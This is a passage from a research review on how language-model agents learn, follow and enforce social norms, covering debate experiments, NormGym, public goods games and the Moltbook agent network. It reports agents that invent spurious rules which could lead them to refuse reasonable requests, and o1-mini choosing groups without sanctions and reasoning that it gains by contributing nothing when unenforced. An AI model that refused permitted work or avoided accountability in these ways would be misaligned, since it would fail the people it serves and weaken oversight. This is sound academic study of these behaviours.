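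A newcomer that follows the rule therefore tends to get more questions right. Its instructions also encourage it to debate and, if the others avoid it, to find a constructive way back into the discussion, but they don't mention a rule.

Each run has one rule and 50 questions. In the early rounds the newcomer mostly just watches the other two, and it takes part more often as the run goes on. Of the 48 rules, 38 concern ordinary features of a text, such as a symbol, a greeting or a 30-word limit. The other ten use invented words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore".

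In the simplest version of the test, the newcomer had a record of what it wrote and what it got back in its last ten debates. Its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent, well short of what it achieved in a community that shared its reasoning unconditionally. Wynn and colleagues also tried a Claude Sonnet model in this version, and it mostly failed to follow the rules too.

### An earlier test with chieftains

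Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a normative module, a separate component that infers a community's norms and steers an agent's output to fit them. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues had tried this two years earlier in *Normative Modules* (2024), with a newcomer that ran on GPT-4. Hadfield co-wrote that paper too.

The setting is a made-up village called Skymeadow, where everyone should harvest the same one of five fruits. One or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest, but the villagers may not obey them. The villagers follow a script and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. A newcomer has to work out which chieftain, if any, the village treats as an authority.

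For each fruit that the newcomer might harvest, the module prompts the language model to predict whether the villagers, and each chieftain, would criticise the choice. It then uses the weighted majority algorithm to give more weight to chieftains whose views match the villagers'. A chieftain loses a fixed share of weight for each wrong prediction. If that share is half, a chieftain who has been wrong four times keeps only a sixteenth of the original weight, and the newcomer largely ignores that chieftain's announcements.

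In one experiment, the only chieftain called for apples while the villagers harvested something else. The newcomer with a module almost stopped picking apples when there were five villagers to criticise it, but still picked some when there was only one. A newcomer without a module kept picking a large share of apples despite the criticism. In another experiment, several chieftains made announcements and the villagers obeyed one of them. The newcomer with a module followed that chieftain in at least 90 per cent of its choices.

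These are good results, but the task was easy. The villagers said what they were criticizing, for instance by reproaching someone for ignoring a particular chieftain, so the newcomer didn't have to guess what it had done wrong. The newcomer in the debates gets only "No response." The newcomer in the village also had only five fruits to choose from. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting just three times.

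### Four modules for the debates

In the debates, the newcomer writes a draft and the module edits it before the others see it. Wynn and colleagues compared four designs:

- **Direct Edit** reads past discussions between the two community members and makes the draft consistent with how they write. It never states a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** reads the same kind of discussions, describes the rule in a sentence or two, and edits the draft to fit the description.
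- **Contrastive** compares those discussions with messages for which the community refused to engage with the newcomer. It looks for the difference and revises its description as more evidence comes in.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps notes on what the newcomer thinks the rule is and what it is unsure about. It also estimates what each community member believes and how strongly that member enforces the rule.

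The modules ran on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano, and the choice of model made a large difference. On average, 69 per cent of messages followed the rule with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. These averages include rounds in which the newcomer was only watching, and early debates when a module had little information, so they probably understate how well the modules did by the end.

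Direct Edit was the most successful design, averaging 61 per cent. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B, because a wrong description of the rule spoils every edit that relies on it.

In a smaller comparison on six rules, with Qwen3 8B in both, the Theory of Mind module followed the rule 20 per cent of the time and Infer + Edit 2 per cent. Wynn and colleagues then added estimates of what the community thought of the newcomer, and separately asked the module for its level of confidence. Neither addition raised the average by more than about one percentage point, and differences this small mean little because the results varied so much from rule to rule.

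The kind of rule also mattered:

| Kind of rule | How often messages followed it |
|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, an emoji or a fixed phrase | 61% |
| Insert an invented word, or begin or end with something fixed | about 45% |
| Use a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Control a feature of the whole response | 32% |
| Replace an ordinary word with an invented one | 30% |
| Meet an exact count | 17% |

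Some of these failures probably have little to do with norms. A model may have learned that "true" must appear exactly twice and still write it too many or too few times. Even Gemma 4 31B met exact counts only 28 per cent of the time, though it followed rules that required a single insertion 83 per cent of the time. Replacing "and" with "drendal" is hard for a similar reason, since one missed "and" breaks the rule.

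Other differences are harder to explain. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when that was the rule, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time under an otherwise identical rule. Wynn and colleagues suggest that how a model splits words into pieces, or which examples it happened to see early on, may matter as much as the rule's complexity.

Some of the modules' instructions also conflict with the rules. The Contrastive module's editor has to produce plain text without special characters, yet about a third of the 48 rules require a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind module is told to ignore differences in length, although two of the rules limit messages to fewer than 30 or 50 words. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge the problem with length. Better instructions might raise the scores without any change in the models.

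### How much did the modules learn from sanctions?

Direct Edit, the most successful module, had no examples of sanctions to learn from. Both it and Infer + Edit work only from discussions in which the community members follow the rule, so they can learn by imitation but can't compare a message that met with refusal to one that didn't. Direct Edit's success is therefore evidence that a language model can pick up a local style, which is only part of learning a norm.

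Theory of Mind and Contrastive do use the newcomer's failures. But their instructions also tell the model that the community has a hidden conversational norm, which may involve required words, symbols or formatting. The Contrastive module's instructions add that anyone who breaks the norm will be excluded. As in the gridworlds, the designers have done much of the detection for the model. It still has to find the particular rule, but it doesn't have to work out that "No response." is a sanction and not, say, a technical fault.

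The version with only a record of past debates had no such help, so it is hard to tell how much of the modules' advantage comes from their design. One test would be to add a sentence about the hidden rule to the newcomer's instructions in that version and change nothing else. If the newcomer's messages then followed the rule about as often as they do with a module, awareness of norms would matter more than a separate module for norms.

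Still, the failure of the simple version is informative. A person who received "No response." in debate after debate would probably start to wonder what the others had in common. The newcomer had the messages it needed to work this out, and its accuracy depended on doing so.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Because community members also have personal habits, Wynn and colleagues gave the two agents habits that the community did not enforce, such as adding a star or using the invented word "velmish". A newcomer could leave these out and still take part in the discussion. The researchers counted over-imitation whenever the newcomer copied at least one habit, whether or not it also followed the rule.

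The combinations of module and model that followed the rule more often also copied more of the habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The two modules that take refusals into account copied the habits somewhat less. Their descriptions of the rule were sometimes wrong. In one run, Theory of Mind's description correctly included the lightning bolt but also required every response to contain a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". In another, the rule was to include a star, but Contrastive's description mentioned only "velmish".

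Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models copy behaviour well but can't tell which behaviour a community enforces. They contrast the models with young children, who also copy a lot but more selectively.

In a typical experiment with children, an adult opens a box to get a reward and adds a useless step, such as tapping the lid first. Many children tap the lid too, and seem to think this is how one *should* open the box. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that children often object, unprompted, when someone else leaves the step out. These children have mistaken a habit for a norm, but they have also understood that norms apply to everyone and that people enforce them.

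Copying more does not always mean understanding less. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) found that older preschoolers over-imitated more than younger ones, and argue that the ability to imitate flexibly develops alongside over-imitation. Similarly, the language models that were better at editing would also be better at inserting any pattern they had detected, whether a norm or a habit. This general skill may partly explain the link between following rules and copying habits.

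Copying everything can also be a sensible strategy. Suppose the newcomer has noticed four features that might be the rule, and adding them takes no effort. If it includes all four, it will get in if any of them is the rule, not just if its best guess is right. More generally, including a feature is worthwhile when pv > c, where p is the chance that leaving it out would lead to exclusion, v is the value of taking part and c is the effort of including it. When c is close to zero, a cautious newcomer should copy nearly everything.

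People do this in a new job, and we don't conclude that they can't recognise norms. Direct Edit's instructions also tell the model to match the patterns in the discussions, so copying the star is part of its task.

This defence doesn't cover the written descriptions. A cautious person might include the star while thinking it probably unnecessary, but Theory of Mind wrote that *every* response must include it. Also, descriptions that captured the rule more accurately were not associated with less copying. An agent that made this mistake among people might criticise a colleague for not following someone else's personal habit.

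### When copying uses up the word limit

The defence also fails if copying is burdensome. Wynn and colleagues tested this by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the community members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, or beginning with a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z. A sonnet alone takes up roughly half the limit. The newcomer and the modules knew about the limit, so they had a good reason to drop the habits and keep the rule.

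Accuracy and rule-following fell sharply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three module models, both fell by more than half in every module.

Preschoolers seem to handle this kind of trade-off better. In *Rational over-imitation*, Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that children copied useless actions less when doing so meant a material loss. Wynn and colleagues use this finding to contrast children with language models. In other experiments, however, children kept copying useless steps even when it put them at a disadvantage, so the evidence is mixed. A fair comparison would also need a task that both children and models could do, with a meaningful loss for both.

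The experiment does not fully establish that the models kept copying. Wynn and colleagues infer this from the fall in performance, which was greatest for the modules and models that had copied most in the earlier test. But performance could also have fallen because a small symbol is harder to notice when every discussion contains a sonnet and a long list of steps, even for a model that doesn't copy the sonnet. Repeating the test with the same habits and no word limit would separate these explanations. If performance still fell, the clutter would be at least part of the cause.

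The limit was also not entirely new, because the newcomer's ordinary instructions already ask for a final response of under 200 words. The main changes were therefore that the habits were longer, the limit was enforced more strictly, and the modules now had information about it.

Another possible explanation is that some rules required long messages, making them impossible to follow under the limit. None of the 48 listed rules requires more than 200 words. However, the paper reports individual results for 71 rules, including 23 missing from the list, and does not mention excluding any. One of those 23 requires more than 200 words, and newcomers followed it only 2 per cent of the time. Even if the test included this rule, one rule could not account for a fall of more than half.

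### Stronger models in a gridworld

Wynn and colleagues draw a broad conclusion about current AI systems from tests of mostly small models. Apart from the Claude Sonnet model in the simple version, none of the models they name was among the most capable available in 2026. Their results do not show how much better a stronger model would do with a module.

Li and colleagues, including Hadfield and one other researcher from the debate study, tested stronger models in NormGym. A newcomer enters a public place such as a café, where six to ten agents walk around, queue, sit down and leave. The 50 possible hidden rules include avoiding one of the doors, queuing in a zigzag, and moving only on even-numbered turns. When an agent breaks a rule, a red X visible to everyone appears on that agent for one step.

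The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. Several test episodes follow, in the same café and in a place it has never seen. To pass an episode, the newcomer must reach two goals without breaking the rule. Standing still therefore fails, and so does ignoring the rule, because the shortest route always breaks it.

| Newcomer | Success in the same place | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 51% |
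| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four smaller models | 3% | 4% |
| Reinforcement-learning agent (better of two designs) | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 91% | 89% |
| Best person on each rule | 88% | 88% |

The reinforcement-learning agent trained for a million steps on each rule, and the language models for 200. Most of what the agent learned did not carry over to a new place, whereas Claude Opus 5 did almost as well there as in the original one. A language model has an advantage over an agent that has only learned which squares to avoid, because it can describe a rule in words and apply the description to a different room.

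GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it knew the rule, so most of its failures came from not working the rule out. The debate results lack this control, so a low score there may reflect either a wrong idea of the rule or trouble carrying it out. The human figure uses the best performance on each of 25 rules, so it shows only that people can solve the tasks. The average participant may have done much worse.

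The models' descriptions of the rule improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the rule and seeing the red X. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly anything from watching agents comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other social groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being sanctioned. The model did not revise its conclusion until it was itself penalised for a move.

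A driver who learned only from being punished for her own mistakes would have to break most of a city's rules before she knew them. Most participants in Li and colleagues' test said they had relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. These self-reports may not be accurate.

NormGym also offers some evidence against the claim that models just copy other agents. Li and colleagues took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as always leaving by the same door. The habit was unrelated to the rule, and nobody enforced it. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect record on six of the eight rules and never mistook the habit for the rule.

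This result does not refute the findings on over-imitation, because the model already found the eight rules easy, and a newcomer that copied the habit could still succeed if it also followed the rule. On one of the two rules where performance fell, the model mistook the other agents' habitual pauses for queueing and giving way, and missed that one door was forbidden.

Stronger models also added many spurious rules. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules after its 200 steps, and 43 per cent of all the rules it listed were spurious. For example, it correctly described how to queue but added that agents must leave by a certain route and stay out of certain areas. The newcomers that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built made similar mistakes, although they reasoned in a completely different way. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules as real or spurious, including those in its own answers, so the exact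 percentages are somewhat uncertain.

An agent can succeed in a café while obeying imaginary rules, as long as those rules don't interfere with its task. In a workplace, such rules could make an agent refuse reasonable requests or bother people with corrections.

### Norms that contradict a model's habits

A real community's norms may conflict with what a model usually does. *SCENE* (2026) tests such conflicts in simulated group chats of up to eight turns. It runs 1,000 chats with each of six models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.1, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

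Some of the norms come in opposite pairs, such as addressing other members formally in one chat and informally in another. All six models broke the formal norm more often than the informal one, by 27 to 44 percentage points. The models habitually write casually, and they often did so despite evidence in the chat that members should write formally.

This error is easier to correct than random mistakes because its direction is predictable. A user could tell the model to be formal, but this works only if someone already knows where the model's habits will cause trouble.

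### Learning without changing the network

The studies of language models take two ideas from the gridworlds: silly rules, as in the berry study, and normative modules, which resemble the separate classifier in CNM agents.

The language model in the debates and in Skymeadow doesn't learn the way the agents in the berry game did. Punishment changed those agents' networks, but the language model's network stays the same. Sanctions change only the text the model reads before it acts and, in Skymeadow, the weights it gives the chieftains.

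A module can find a rule within a few dozen debates, and people can read and correct its description of the rule. The agent can also keep separate descriptions for separate communities. But in the debates, the modules draw on at most the last ten discussions, so an exception that came up earlier may be lost unless the description mentions it. The underlying model also keeps its existing tendencies.

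The berry agents also had to learn to enforce rules, but the newcomer in the debates only has to detect a rule and follow it. It never enforces the rule by refusing to answer anyone.

Training could teach a language model how to learn norms in general, so that it would need less help from a module. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL 4B, a small model, training it on 33 of their 50 rules and testing it on the other 17. In the best method, the model practised both choosing permitted actions and judging whether other agents' actions broke the rule. The model succeeded in none of the 51 test episodes before training and seven (14 per cent) afterwards.

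That is a small improvement, and the test rules were variants of the training rules. Even after training, the model still learned almost nothing from watching others. Li and colleagues note that they trained only a relatively small model, so their result does not show how the same training would affect a model like Claude Opus 5.

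## Do groups of language-model agents enforce norms?

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI agents will have to punish norm violations as well as follow norms. Businesses normally don't want to deal with a supplier who ignores court orders, so he loses customers. If AI agents take over purchasing and consider only price and delivery times, he loses no customers for it, and his competitors have less reason to obey the courts.

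### What the agents would consult

The agent that chooses a retailer's suppliers might face problems besides a salesperson's hostile emails. A local politician might ask it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier, late with its last orders, might offer to send cryptocurrency to the agent's own wallet in return for a new contract. A third supplier might have won a court judgment against the retailer over unpaid bills and refuse to deliver anything else until it is paid. The agent has to decide whom to refuse, and in the last case the offender may be its own employer.

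Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose several institutions that could help. Certificate authorities, which confirm that a website is what it claims to be, could also certify that an agent meets a standard of conduct, and withdraw the certificate if the agent no longer meets it. This would require new technology, because today's certificates cover only identity. Reputation networks, like the ratings on shopping sites, could record how an agent has behaved so that others can refuse to deal with it. Platforms already use shared registries to recognise known images of child abuse, and similar registries could help an AI tutor keep to materials that parents and teachers have approved.

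They also propose a new kind of body, the Model Specification Institution. A citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury would write down a community's standards and publish examples for training AI systems. The institution would also answer agents' questions as they arose, by asking human jurors or predicting what jurors would decide. Democratic procedures, not AI companies, would determine who served on it.

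A retailers' association could set up such a body and commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure. The agent could then easily turn down the politician. If he instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent would need to find out whether a court had agreed, and the body might have to rule on the case.

### The worry about machines that punish

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want the punishment to be fair, and they do not want agents to act as citizens with political views or to press business partners to abandon a party.

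An agent could respect these limits and still do a lot of harm by making the same mistake in many places at once. A supplier unfairly refused by one shop can sell to another, but if the agents of a thousand shops consult the same institution and it misjudges her, she may have nobody left to sell to. Human punishment is patchier. Among the Ju/'hoansi, for example, many people held back from punishing, which gave the accused some protection.

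Language models may also overestimate how much people punish. Rai and colleagues found that models predict more anger and confrontation after a norm violation than people show. An agent that based its own punishments on such predictions would be too harsh. However, predicting that others will punish is different from giving up one's own resources to punish someone, and agents in the group experiments showed little sign of punishing too much.

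### Conventions can do without punishment

Some shared patterns, called conventions, need no enforcement because each person already has a reason to conform. Once everyone drives on the left, for example, a driver who switches to the right endangers herself. Queuing needs a norm, because someone who pushes in gets home sooner unless somebody objects.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models could form a convention. In the main experiment, the software repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five interactions, and its instructions described a game with one partner, without mentioning a group.

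The researchers used three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with every agent in a group running on the same model. Groups on all four models came to agree on a single letter, by the fifteenth round for all but the oldest model. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. No agent imposed the 50-point loss, and both players lost the same amount whichever of them had departed from the group's usual choice, so the loss wasn't a sanction.

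Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no measurable preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues examined this using only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By its third interaction, it chose M about 56 per cent of the time.

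The difference came from how agents responded to two failures in a row. After failing with M and then Q, agents chose M next 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. As M became more common, agents matched on it more often, which made it more common still.

This resembles the bandwagon effect in the CNM games, where a small early difference could grow into a group-wide rule. Chance alone would make each letter win about equally often over many runs, but these groups also amplified a hidden tendency of the model, which all 24 copies shared. Groups that mix several models might behave differently, and Flint Ashery and colleagues leave that test to future work.

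They also added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of a group on Llama 3, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent on Llama 2. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. The threshold of about 25 per cent that the experiment with people suggested is therefore a poor guide to how groups of language models will behave.

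### Had the models seen the game before?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been reproducing text they were trained on. They showed 14 models the description of the game and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice. If a model can already predict how such experiments end, agreement among its copies is weak evidence that a convention arose spontaneously.

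In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models had recognised a different game. When asked, every model they tested said it was playing against a single opponent. The best strategy against one opponent is to keep using the first letter that matches. In a large group, this would leave different pairs stuck on different letters, so the advice the models had read would have made agreement harder. That advice also wouldn't explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn a settled convention.

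The reply is convincing about which letter the groups settled on and how they changed their choice, but less so about why the agents coordinated at all. Repeating what worked and switching after a failure are enough to bring many groups to agreement, and a model could have learned both habits from its training text. But a model's ability to name a game when asked does not show that it uses this knowledge when it plays.

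Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model could have read about, though they admit this is hard. They also note that people can have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to play as the textbooks predict.

### Paying to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents enforce cooperation at their own expense. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so it earned the most by contributing nothing while the others contributed.

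Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. Members of one group could spend up to 20 extra tokens on sanctions, while members of the other could not sanction anyone. Each token spent either rewarded another agent with one token or punished it by taking away three. The instructions did not suggest that agents should cooperate.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments for every 100 rewards |
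|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 166 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 |

The paper's title refers to the models in the last three rows, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and contributed less than the others. The pattern is not uniform, since o3-mini at its medium setting always joined the group with sanctions and never contributed five tokens or fewer. Two other reasoning models ran only once each. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how later reasoning models would play.

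Llama 3.3 agents contributed as much as people did, but they mostly used rewards, whereas people mostly used punishments. That ratio doesn't show how much the agents punished, but their earnings could indicate it, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys four tokens. Given their average contribution, the Llama agents should have earned about 51 tokens per round, but they earned 46.8. If punishment accounts for the gap, each agent spent roughly one token per round on it, even though none had contributed five tokens or fewer. The Llama agents may have punished regularly, but for fairly small shortfalls or for no good reason.

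The GPT-4o groups show that agents can cooperate without punishing. They had no free-riders and contributed without prior enforcement, whereas in the berry game enforcement came before compliance. Training on text and human feedback that favour helpfulness may have led GPT-4o to cooperate, as punishment led the gridworld agents to comply.

Using seven copies of one model also makes cooperation easier. If the copies reason alike, they will often make similar choices without any norm to coordinate them. The retailer's agent would have to deal with agents built on other models, and some of those agents might look for partners to exploit.

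The choice of group also matters for Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's proposal. In more than two-thirds of its choices, o1-mini stayed out of the group where others could punish it. In one round without sanctions, it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because cooperation was not enforced there. If joining a reputation network is voluntary, the agents it is most needed for may not join.

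### Punishing the wrong agents

A sanction can teach a norm only if violators are more likely to receive it than those who comply. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that this condition failed in another public goods game, with four players. Agents that contributed *more* received more punishment, and allowing punishment slightly reduced contributions.

Some people also punish generous players, often as revenge for having been punished. Revenge doesn't seem to explain what the agents did, because the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it imposed in the next. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.12 across model sizes.

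The berry game's rewards would have corrected this mistake, but the language models got no such correction. If a newcomer joined their group and adjusted its behaviour to avoid punishment, it would learn to contribute less.

### The effect of asking about the norm

Members of a group may cooperate without sharing a norm. They might be imitating one another or expecting some later advantage. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations for cooperation by asking agents after each round which contribution was typical and which was socially acceptable.

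Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four, and each could contribute up to ten tokens per round. The study used four fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran each condition ten times per model. In some conditions, agents talked before contributing. In others, they rated one another afterwards, and those with good ratings were more likely to be chosen for later groups. The software excluded an agent if its ratings fell far enough.

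The questions alone raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. The agents could see their earlier answers when they made their next decision, so the questions also reminded them that a standard might exist. Neither discussion nor ratings consistently increased contributions when the questions were included. This complicates measuring norms among language models, because the measurement can help create them.

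The answers became more alike over time, especially when agents could talk. Agents agreed more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable. Agents that had contributed less than they called acceptable tended to contribute more in the next round. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, perhaps because it left the question about acceptability unanswered a quarter of the time.

The ratings were the closest thing to sanctions in this experiment. Agents that contributed less than their groupmates got worse ratings and weaker ties, but this had only a small effect on their next contributions. Discussion had a much larger effect. The group excluded fewer than 1 per cent of agents, so the experiment provides little evidence of how agents would respond to a serious threat of exclusion. The results suggest that agents adjust more readily when others tell them what is wrong than when their standing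 falls without explanation. This is consistent with the debates, where newcomers learned little from being shut out.

### When the prompt supplies the punisher

Muralidharan and colleagues also wrote a different tendency to cooperate into each agent's instructions. Other experiments script the roles more heavily. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which agents formed metanorms through conversation and began punishing agents that failed to punish norm violators. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) attributes this work to Horiguchi and colleagues.

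However, the researchers had set each agent's "vengefulness" and "boldness". A model told that it is vengeful starts with a reason to punish rule-breakers, much as the berry agents started with a reward for it. The experiment can show how vengeful characters settle into a system of punishment, but not that the models would punish without that instruction.

The survey describes another experiment in which researchers chose the initial norms and the direction in which they should develop, and agents that conformed better were more likely to reproduce. This selection process supplied much of the pressure to conform that would otherwise have to come from the group's own sanctions.

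### A silly rule for language models

None of these experiments tests whether a pointless rule helps a group of language models enforce a useful one. Researchers could easily test this in the public goods game by telling some groups that contributions should be an even number of tokens, letting agents punish odd ones, and seeing whether those groups became better at punishing free-riders.

The extra practice probably wouldn't help much, because a language model punishes by writing a number and doesn't need to learn to chase or aim. But the agents still can't know at the start how many others will enforce a rule, and odd contributions could give everyone an early, fairly harmless way to find out.

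### Complaints on a network for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes it as similar to Reddit, with communities for different topics, comments, votes and a reputation score. Many of its members work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents. The site might show what agents do when no researcher has given them a cooperation game to play, because nobody designed it as an experiment.

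For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,000 agents over the first month. They looked for norms in 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. They used software to sort each community's posts into clusters of similar text, then used a language model to classify whether ten typical posts from each cluster followed a clear norm. In 130 of the communities, the model classified at least one cluster as following a clear norm.

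This method finds regularities rather than norms. Posts that all begin the same way may come from a template, and a cluster of posts doesn't show what would happen to an agent that wrote differently.

The evidence about complaints is more relevant. Agents were flooding the site with posts that created tokens in a trading scheme, and on 9 February these made up 96 per cent of all posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. One complained that the feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning machine-readable code. Some complaints came from communities that the flood had not reached, so the agents that wrote them may have been objecting on behalf of others, as third-party punishers do.

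But counting complaints doesn't show that they worked. A complaint is a sanction only if it makes the offender worse off, for instance by leading others to avoid the offender, and a program that posts tokens automatically may never read the complaint. Two-thirds of posts on the site got no comment, and fewer than 1 per cent of comments belonged to a deeper conversation, so an agent would often have got no response whether it broke a local norm or followed it.

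Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how agents respond to instructions that might be dangerous to carry out. OpenClaw is the software that many of the site's agents run on. They marked a post as instructional if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "should", as 18 per cent of the 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents did. They also searched 5,712 comments for cautionary language such as "unsafe" or "don't do this", and found it more often in replies to instructional posts.

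Manik and Wang interpret this as norm enforcement, but the keywords alone can't support that conclusion. "You should use a longer password" counts as an instruction, and a reply agreeing that short passwords are risky could count as a warning against that instruction. Even a real warning isn't necessarily a sanction. They could not see whether any agent followed the instructions or changed its behaviour after a warning.

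### Who wrote the posts?

Both studies treat the posts as the work of agents, and Manik and Wang state that the data contain nothing written by people. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) gives strong reasons to doubt this. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but a security firm found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them. Anyone with the right access key could post as an agent, and four accounts produced about a third of the comments in the data.

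Li used the timing of agents' posts to estimate how many acted without prompting. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an unprompted agent should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. A result near zero means the agent posted at almost perfectly regular intervals, and a result above one means the gaps varied by more than their average length.

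Li takes scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 per cent scored below 0.5 and 55 per cent scored above 1. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check on this interpretation, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Irregular posters made up 88 per cent of the agents that returned in the first six hours.

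The check is limited because an attentive owner will reconnect her agent quickly whether or not she tells it what to post. Posting times can also mislead, since an agent may post irregularly because it only occasionally finds something worth posting, and a person could schedule her own messages every four hours. Li found no link between timing and other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. The percentages are therefore rough, but they still show that a complaint on Moltbook may not be an agent's own response to a violation.

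Owners also influence agents that post by themselves. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints one such set of rules, under which the agent must avoid controversial positions and not follow instructions in other agents' posts. An agent with these rules would look well socialised from its first day on the site, even if nobody there had ever objected to another agent's behaviour.

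Researchers could avoid this problem by running their own agents on such a site with no instructions about conduct, and having other agents object to a harmless habit in some communities but not in others. If the researchers' agents dropped the habit only where others objected to it, and then began to object to it in later arrivals, they would have learned a norm from sanctions and helped to enforce it.
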